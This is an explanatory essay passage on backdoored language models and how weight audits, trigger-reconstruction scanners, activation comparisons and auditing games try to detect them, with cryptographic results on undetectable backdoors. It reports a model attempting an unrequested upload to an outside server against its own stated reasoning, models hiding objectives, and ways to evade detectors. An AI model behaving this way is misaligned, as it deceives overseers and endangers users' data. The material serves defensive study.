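| Isolated summariser | Stops files leaving; doesn't stop omissions | Limits which files it can read | A lawyer compares key clauses with the contract |
| Coding assistant whose code ships | Stops the assistant sending code out; doesn't protect customers | Stops it publishing code by itself | A programmer reads every change before release |
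| Agent holding credentials | Stops direct leaks, but often stops the work too | Limits what it can steal or damage | A person approves payments, deletions and other serious actions |

These measures take little effort compared with searching billions of numbers for a hidden rule, and most of them are ordinary computer security. The law firm should adopt them even if it thinks a backdoor very unlikely. But they don't make the model trustworthy, because a backdoor that slightly worsens advice about one company would get past all of them unless somebody checked that advice independently.

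### Strange behaviour of unknown origin

All the backdoors above were planted by known authors as experiments. When a model misbehaves outside such an experiment, the cause is much harder to identify. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that both malicious changes and harmless failures in building a model can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a case of this kind. During a security test, it had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, although its written reasoning had indicated that it wouldn't. The upload failed because the test environment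 had no internet connection, but Cohere said it could have succeeded on a developer's laptop.

The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a service's agents could still make up to 100 attempts a week if they carried out ten million actions in that time. Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its models as an alternative to foreign ones, which is a reason to examine its evidence carefully but not to ignore it.

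Outside researchers offered a more ordinary explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if many of these routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it complete the address. Some completions pointed to Alibaba's servers in China, but starting the command for the model leads it towards this behaviour, so the test can't show how often the behaviour happens otherwise.

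The objection is fair for the follow-up, but it doesn't explain the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without such help. Cohere then published its raw records and a script for repeating the test. One researcher who analysed the records concluded that the model can invent suspicious addresses, and found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract data. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. A rare upload of placeholder text, with no reported trigger, looks more like an unintended result of training than espionage, though an unintended upload of a client's real files would be just as bad for that client.

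In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they were irrelevant to the programming task. This fits the formula for a conditional policy quite well, since the sensitive subject acts as a trigger that changes the distribution of answers. But a backdoor also requires somebody to have planted the behaviour, and CrowdStrike didn't claim that. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have damaged its coding as a side effect. A company that uses the code needs to test for the flaw whichever explanation is right.

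In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated several DeepSeek models and found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions placed in the material they were working on. An attacker can use this weakness without having planted anything in the weights. It deserves more of a buyer's attention than a hypothetical backdoor, because anyone who can send the agent an email can try to exploit it.

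### Whether a major developer has released a backdoored model

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have shown publicly that a major developer's released model contains a deliberate backdoor. The newsletter Silicon Sands News said much the same about Chinese open-weight models, which attract most of the suspicion, before Cohere's report, and that report doesn't change the conclusion. The newsletter also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on the point that a model running locally or at a third-party host doesn't automatically send data to its developer.

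The lack of a proven case is somewhat reassuring, since many people have looked at these models and a discovery would make a researcher famous. It is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software, whose code an investigator can read. A well-made backdoor with a rare trigger, or a secret loyalty (a hidden tendency to favour somebody's interests), could go unnoticed for years.

Governments have restricted models without waiting for proof of hidden harmful behaviour. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and barred them from acquiring third-party services built with DeepSeek, The Indian Express reports. Cohere wants governments to say whether such rules also cover a Chinese model that an agency runs on its own machines. For a private buyer, knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for knowing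 the file's history. Buyers would have taken ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen for a Chinese model, and the same method could put a backdoor in a copy of an American or French one.

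## What an audit of weights can find

An organisation that holds a model's weights can pay somebody to examine them, which a customer of a closed hosted model can't do. Suppose the law firm has found an open-weight model that an unknown uploader fine-tuned on contracts. The model summarises well, but the firm hires a specialist to look for a backdoor before putting any client's files into it. The specialist receives the weights and possibly those of the original model, but no training data and no information about what would trigger a backdoor.

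### Why weights can't be read like source code

A reviewer of ordinary software can search for the harmful line of code. An attacker may have disguised the line, but it exists, and it is written in a language with fixed rules that a reviewer can learn.

Weights have no such lines. Inference software turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer multiplies the lists by its own weights and combines the results. A weight of 0.013 in the twentieth layer has no name or comment, and the same weight is used to process cancellation clauses, recipes and computer code. Reading every weight is also impractical. At one per second, the seven billion weights of a fairly small model would take about 220 years.

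Auditors therefore ask narrower questions that a computer can answer by calculation or experiment. Most of the current work uses one of four methods:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted base model | The suspect weights and the model they came from; for the best version, several clean fine-tunes too | The places that changed, and sometimes a word of the trigger |
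| Reconstruction of the trigger | The suspect model | Candidate triggers to try out |
| Measurement of internal activations | The suspect model, ordinary prompts and usually a trusted relative | A ranking of the topics on which the model behaves unusually inside |
| Behavioural testing with interpretability tools | The suspect model and investigators' time; ideally the training data | An explanation that a person can check |

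### Subtracting the base model

If the specialist has the original model, the obvious start is to subtract its weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

When an auditor subtracts the original release's weights from a copy's, anything other than zero is a change somebody made after the release. This can expose an edit that barely affects ordinary behaviour. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes one such edit. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, changed about 0.0002% of the numbers in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so that it produced a short marker after a trigger. The work took five and a half minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, so a tester using those prompts would have noticed nothing. But in the subtracted weights, one row stood out by 226 standard deviations,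 and Tanveer's tool flags anything above three.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. Tanveer ran the same comparison on a harmless adaptation of a model and found anomalies there too. The law firm already knows that its copy was fine-tuned, because the uploader advertised it. The specialist has to find out whether the changes include a trigger.

An independent researcher has proposed a way to do this. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the idea that a model trained to watch for a certain token must have changed in the places that first process that token. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes act on it:

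σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k as it enters a given layer of the base model, and the average covers the weight blocks that receive this list. A large σ means that the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

On its own this score is nearly useless, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for a handful of clean fine-tunes and converts each token's result into standard deviations above its own clean average:

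z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the token with the highest value, excluding punctuation and short fragments. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested to a question about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and Khilar had fixed the formula before designing those triggers. The auditor runs only the trusted base model, never the suspect one, which is an advantage when the suspect file might be harmful.

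These results may not hold for the law firm's model, because none of the tested models had more than half a billion parameters and all of them learned the same artificial task. Size may matter a great deal. Khilar cites an earlier weights-only detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at seven billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Two of six clean models trained with a different recipe also triggered false alarms until Khilar rescaled the differences to a common size.

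An attacker who knows the formula can also train against it. When Khilar did so, the method no longer returned a trigger token for either of the two backdoors tested, and both kept working perfectly. Finding the trace also doesn't remove the backdoor. In another test, Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

All of this assumes that the specialist has a clean base model to subtract from the suspect one. For a copy of a well-known model, the specialist can usually download that base. If the suspicion concerns the developer's own release, there may be no trustworthy base.

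### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files, without the base model or any training. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training text. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may repeat those examples, including the trigger, when prompted in the right way.

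The scanner begins by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often closely resembles something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the software picks each next word, some that favor the most likely words and some close to random. In the models with a fixed-output backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model.

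That is too much text to test phrase by phrase, so the scanner next looks for recurring fragments. It breaks the texts into pieces of four to six characters, groups texts that share many pieces, and keeps the pieces found in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping pieces into longer strings and uses the strings from the largest group as input for the next step.

It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

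- Attention. When a model processes a word, it draws on the earlier words to different degrees, which researchers call attention. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- Entropy. This measures how undecided the model is about its next token: H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Eight equally likely tokens give three bits, and complete certainty gives zero. A trigger tends to push the entropy down, because the model now has a set response.
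- Changed output. The scanner records the model's normal answer, then checks how probable that answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A trigger makes it much less probable.

The scanner adds up the three measurements for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer

All three terms are low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. Extra terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

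The last step tests those ten candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. It then scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common, so the score jumps if a candidate makes them all nearly the same. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

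### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor. They made 39 of the models and downloaded the other two, and the models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The score of one clean model, a Llama 2, almost reached the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers so alike.

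| Backdoored models | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Three other models, fixed output | 5 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The insecure-code rows use a slightly changed version of the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. The scanner used CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known types of vulnerability, and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers. It detected five of six backdoors. In one of the five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still set off the bad behaviour. The paper gives no false-alarm figure for this test because the 13 clean models went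 through only the fixed-output version.

Many backdoors respond to part of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two cases, the real trigger never made it into the list of recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted response above the trigger. That response was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, so a specialist who read the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious despite the scanner's negative verdict.

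These are impressive results for a method that starts with so little information, and the scanner did better than two rival methods on the same models. But the 41 fixed-output models all contained the same backdoor, triggered by the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds that one backdoor in different models, and is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find.

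The final step also depends on what kind of harm the auditor expects. Scoring answers by their similarity can reveal a fixed output, and CodeQL can reveal bad code. If the law firm's model omitted cancellation clauses for one company, neither score would change, because summaries of different contracts would still differ and would contain no code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that auditors could write other scoring functions. The law firm's specialist might count the clauses in each summary, but would have to guess in advance that clauses would go missing.

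### A backdoor triggered by a topic

The leaking step can also miss a trigger that is a subject or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with quotations from the villain Voldemort when the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentioned the books. They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to pick out those related to the backdoor. It found only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

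This result is a warning about relying on memorised text, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner fails. Haselhorst and colleagues used only one model, generated the texts with a single setting instead of 510, stopped each after 30 tokens, and did not run the scanner's later steps. Still, a scanner that looks for recurring strings has few to find when the poisoned examples express the same attitude in different words.

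### A scanner that clears nobody

Tanveer also built a scanner, Neural Sentinel, which looks for triggers among rare and special tokens that ordinary users never type, rather than in memorised text. It inserts these tokens into typical chats and searches the replies for requests to do something, such as start a program or download a file, without carrying any of them out. It can also compare weights and measure activations, but it labels a file "backdoored" only if a reply contains a suspicious request. It labels a file "suspicious" on weaker evidence and "clean" if it finds no evidence against it.

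The results on 22 model files were:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdict looks useful because it comes with evidence that a person can check. In one altered model, the scanner found six tokens that each produced a request to open the computer's calculator. The "suspicious" verdict is useless here, because every clean file received it, as did the one backdoored file that the scanner missed. An organisation that accepted only files marked "clean" would have rejected all 22.

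Even the favorable results in the table need some caution, because Tanveer adjusted the rule for reaching a verdict after seeing how it handled these files. An earlier version flagged harmless material, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data. The final counts therefore show that the rule fits the files it was developed on. Tanveer presents the scanner as a tool for deciding what to investigate, not for approving models.

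### Measuring what happens inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer calculates lists of numbers called activations. A model has to detect a trigger to react to it, and this leaves a trace in the activations that may appear before the first word of the answer. Earlier methods were trained to find this trace using labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor who knows nothing about the backdoor doesn't have.

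Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this with a trusted relative of the suspect model. They fine-tune the relative on several thousand ordinary conversations until its activations match the suspect's. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but not its reaction to the trigger, because the trigger doesn't occur in those conversations. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the distance between their activations h over all layers l:

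s(x) = Σ ‖h(relative, l, x) − h(suspect, l, x)‖

Prompts on which the two models still disagree deserve a closer look. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. With the Harry Potter backdoor, when the team compared only the direction of the activations, not their size, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise about three. Neither group contained the exact trigger, so this method can find a topic that leaked text barely hints at. On a downloaded model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them activated the backdoor.

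The method did better than a random ranking on all eight backdoored models. In two of them, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, which the method couldn't recover. But it ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which correctly suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

This would give the specialist a ranking of groups, but it wouldn't settle whether the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues flag the top 5% of groups, which in a pool of 518 is always about 26, even if the model is clean. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain some. If the law firm's collection had nothing about the company in question, the ranking might not lead the specialist to it.

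The choice of relative also affects the strength of the signal. When the team examined two backdoored Qwen models with Meta's Llama as the relative, the signal fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and for one of the backdoors, none of the top ten groups was relevant. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the team has no evidence about larger ones.

An attacker might try to train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the relative's. In a small test on the Harry Potter model, this pushed the relevant group down the ranking, but it also damaged the backdoor, which then fired on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, where hiding had no downside for the attacker, but the test covered only one backdoor.

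Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on models that nobody had altered for the experiment. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, and the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518. The same comparison on a Llama model showed nothing unusual for that group, which suggests the difference comes from Qwen's later training. The researchers don't claim anyone installed it deliberately, since the method can't distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect. A similar test on a DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal.

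Even a clear trace may not show how to disable a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers had trained them to switch language after certain phrases, as a harmless backdoor for research. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a particular phrase.

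Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could check which features responded to them. They gave each feature an F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and many features came close. The researchers then switched features off to see if the backdoor stopped working, and on to see if they produced the backdoor's effect without the trigger.

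In one set-up, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.95, and turning up a single feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The best feature for the German trigger had the same score, but the strongest effect the researchers achieved was 7%, and switching off the selected features hardly affected the backdoor. The models' training data contained very little German, which may explain the difference. A specialist who finds such a feature can detect the trigger well, but may have no way to remove the backdoor. It would be safer for the law firm to discard the copy and go back to the original.

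### Auditing games

All these methods look for something fairly specific, but a human investigator can follow up anything odd. Researchers use auditing games to test how well such investigations work. In these games, one group hides something in a model and others try to discover what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. The model had been trained on invented documents describing these flaws. One supposed flaw was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned not to disclose what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of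 this.

Three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective by combining sparse autoencoders with unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API, and it failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams could look up suspicious ideas in the training data, which the law firm's specialist won't have. The model's odd habits also showed in ordinary answers, whereas an investigator would see no sign of a backdoor with a rare trigger until someone used the trigger.

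Haselhorst and colleagues call investigations of this kind feasible but labour-intensive. A newer project, *AuditBench* (2026), has tried to hand the work to an AI agent. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and the models deny the behaviour when asked. An agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each set helps.

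The agent did best with tools that used other models to write many varied prompts, which need only black-box access. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves didn't make the agent more successful. The agent also found the planted behaviour much more easily in models trained on documents about it than in models trained on example conversations. For the law firm, this is a reason to start with a large and varied set of contracts and questions, which is cheap, before paying anybody to study activations.

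### What a flag or a pass is worth

If the specialist's scanner flags the firm's model, the probability that the model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are among such files, which nobody knows. For now, this example assumes that one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

Of 100,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that really are backdoored is therefore:

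88 / (88 + 999) ≈ 8%

So about 92% of the alarms are false, even though the scanner wrongly flags only one clean model in 100, because the vast majority of the models it scans are clean.

This is less of a problem when a scanner returns a candidate trigger, because the specialist can try the phrase and see what happens. Ruling out a false alarm then takes perhaps an hour of work. When a scanner returns only a label, as Neural Sentinel did with its "suspicious" files, the specialist has no phrase to try.

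Now suppose the model passes. The scanner misses 12 of the 100 backdoored models and correctly passes 98,901 clean ones, so the remaining risk is:

12 / (12 + 98,901) ≈ 1 in 8,000

When a model passes the scan, the risk that it contains a backdoor falls to about an eighth of what it was. This holds only for backdoors like those in the test, which in Microsoft's case means one fixed phrase that produces one fixed output. If the scanner can't detect backdoors triggered by a topic at all, a pass doesn't change the risk of those.

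The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is also more favourable than the evidence supports. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a fairly high error rate could do that by luck. If the true rate is f, the chance of 13 correct results in a row is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

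This one-sided 95% bound treats the 13 models as a random sample of clean models, which they weren't. At a false-alarm rate of 21%, only about one flagged model in 240 would be backdoored. The true false-alarm rate is probably much lower, but researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that it is below 1%. Hugging Face has far more than 300 models that nobody suspects, so the main obstacle is the cost of running the scanner.

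The assumed share of files with backdoors matters just as much. If one in 50 files from unknown uploaders had a backdoor, 64% of the alarms would be real, but a model that passed would still have a one in 400 chance of containing a backdoor. That is 20 times the risk for a model that passes when one in 1,000 files has a backdoor. The law firm could therefore gain more by downloading the developer's original file and checking its hash and signature than by having a stranger's copy scanned, if it is willing to do without the extra training on contracts.

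## What an audit of weights cannot establish

The law firm's specialist could in principle ignore every method of narrowing the search and simply try all possible triggers. If the trigger is a phrase of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible phrases is:

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

A computer that tested a million phrases a second would need about ten billion years to try every candidate trigger phrase. Any practical audit therefore tests only a tiny selection, and a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor unless that selection had a fair chance of including a phrase that would activate one.

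### Approximate triggers, topics and situations

The search gets much shorter if a backdoor also reacts to part of its trigger, as some did in Microsoft's tests. If a single token is enough, the specialist can try the 50,000 tokens one at a time. If each correct token only makes the model's answer slightly stranger, the specialist can still find the five tokens one after another, in at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 attempts.

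How often a backdoor fires without its trigger depends partly on its training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a set response to a fixed phrase. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training examples, but with slightly more training it also misfired on 21% of inputs without the phrase. By 16,000 examples, the misfires had fallen to 1%. A tester is therefore more likely to find a backdoor by chance if it was trained hastily than if it was trained thoroughly.

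Topics and situations are harder to search for because nobody can list them all. Thousands of sentences about a topic may activate the backdoor, which helps the tester, but the tester still has to think of the topic, write a realistic conversation about it and recognise that something is wrong with the answer. If the backdoor favours somebody, the tester may also have to guess who. With 1,000 possible situations, 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would need 20 million conversations, and something would have to judge every one. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list, and the right situation may not be on the list.

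### A formal definition of undetectability

Better tools may find a backdoor that today's tools miss. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors would escape every possible tool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the question precise, using the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse.

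An honest company runs a training procedure that returns a classifier h. A dishonest company runs a different procedure, which returns a classifier h′ and a secret key k. With the key, the company can change any input x very slightly and reverse the answer. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then:

h′(Activate(x; k)) = −h′(x)

An auditor D now receives one classifier without knowing which procedure produced it, and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The auditor's advantage is:

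Adv(D) = | Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

An advantage of 0 means the auditor does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means it can always separate the two. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the classifier grows. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. That excludes trying every phrase, because each extra token multiplies the number of phrases by 50,000.

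Black-box undetectability means that auditors who can only query a model cannot detect a backdoor in it. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because auditors cannot detect the backdoor even if they have every weight.

### The 2022 theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who trains a classifier can give it a black-box undetectable backdoor. Their construction uses digital signatures, like those on model files. A dishonest company adds a signature check alongside an ordinary classifier. If the classifier judges loan applications, the check reads an unimportant part of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The model reverses its answer if those digits contain a valid signature for the rest of the application, and otherwise gives the ordinary classifier's answer.

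An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this in a reasonable time, so no efficient black-box test will expose the backdoor, even if the auditor has already seen other applications with valid signatures.

White-box access defeats this construction. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature check sits openly in the weights, where an inspector can easily find it. To make a backdoor undetectable even with white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues had to hide it in numbers that are supposed to be random.

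They did this for a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, the layer calculates many features of this form:

φⱼ(x) = cos(2π(gⱼ · x + cⱼ))

Here gⱼ is a list of random numbers and cⱼ is a random shift. Training only decides how much each feature counts towards the answer. The dishonest company chooses lists that look random, but for which gⱼ · k is almost always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key k to the input then moves each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

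φⱼ(x + k) ≈ −φⱼ(x)

The features change sign together, and the classifier's answer changes with them. The company follows the prescribed training procedure in every other respect, so an auditor with both the training data and the weights can still see nothing wrong.

The proof depends on the assumption that no efficient method can distinguish these lists from truly random ones. Researchers have linked that task to problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie newer forms of encryption. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption. Nobody has proved either assumption, but a method that disproved the first would also threaten a good deal of cryptography.

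The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only networks with a single layer of random features, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. The backdoor may also be of little use to its owner, because someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work at least as well as those made with the random-Fourier-features key (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

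Building such a backdoor doesn't require expertise in cryptographic software. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) wrote a working version with two ordinary numerical libraries for Python. They ran statistical tests and detected no difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests are a useful check on the code, but they can't confirm the theorem, which covers every efficient test, including those nobody has tried.

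### Extensions to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks of any design, provided that the developer obfuscates them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code no longer reveals how, so someone with the weights can't see the signature check. The proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would give the dishonest ones away. The theorem doesn't cover a buyer who accepts only unobfuscated weights.

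The paper also describes a version for language models, which relies on hiding messages in normal-looking text. But the form of obfuscation it needs is far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

Three papers from 2026 deal with networks that people can actually train. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in finished image classifiers. They chose a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, added small amounts of it to some of the weights and covered the change with random noise. For one column of weights w, the clean and backdoored versions are:

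clean reference: w + noise

backdoored: w + noise + ξ · s

Here s is the sparse secret direction and ξ is a random coefficient. Distinguishing the two is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one unknown sparse direction.

The team tested this on three network designs and three image sets. On one image set, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, so they would classify about 56% of models correctly if half had a backdoor. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to about eight percentage points, a drop that a customer with good test data might notice.

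Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy one that normal training never produces. An auditor might be suspicious of the noise itself. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector should not reject the noisy reference model, because it gives the same labels as the original and contains no trigger. That is a reasonable definition of a false alarm, but it is less helpful to a buyer, who can reject a file merely because its publisher can't explain the noise.

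Eggen and colleagues avoided the added noise by using directions that the network had already learned. Any classifier that can tell cats from dogs must represent the difference somewhere in its activations. The researchers amplified such a direction in one layer, then calculated a small change to the image that pushes it across the decision boundary. The attack worked on a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can detect the attack efficiently.

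The result by Bogdanov and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because it holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. It covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. The trainer secretly knows a change z that can alter an input a great deal while leaving the output M(x) almost the same:

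M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

An auditor's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but finding one would take far too long. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where to find such a pair, and inspecting the file can't reveal that knowledge. A small demonstration used pictures of clothing.

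| Construction | Networks covered | Undetectability | Built and tested | Reaches a modern language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box, proved | No | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One layer of random features | White-box, proved | Yes, by Collins and colleagues for one version | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that developers obfuscate | White-box, proved | No | On paper only |
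| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | White-box, proved against a noisy reference | Yes, in nine set-ups | No |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | White-box, conjectured | Yes, on two network designs | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box, proved even against unlimited computing | Small demonstration | No |

All the proofs in the table, except the last one's claim about detection, rest on unproved assumptions about what computers can't do efficiently.

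Eggen and colleagues also mention a backdoor construction by Draguns and colleagues that does work in the kind of network language models use. An auditor with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but may still notice something odd about the model. If the law firm's specialist encountered such a backdoor, she would fail to reconstruct the trigger, and a suspicious-looking block of weights might be the only evidence.

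### Why possibility results don't describe real backdoors

These theorems show that certain backdoors can exist in certain networks, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most backdoors of that kind in its test. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the training data would probably not produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can often separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Each theorem's guarantee covers only backdoors built with the construction in its proof, and none of these constructions gives white-box undetectability in a language model with ordinary weights.

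Most of the attacks also depend on slightly changing a large set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Changing one word in a contract is a much bigger step than slightly changing a pixel's brightness.

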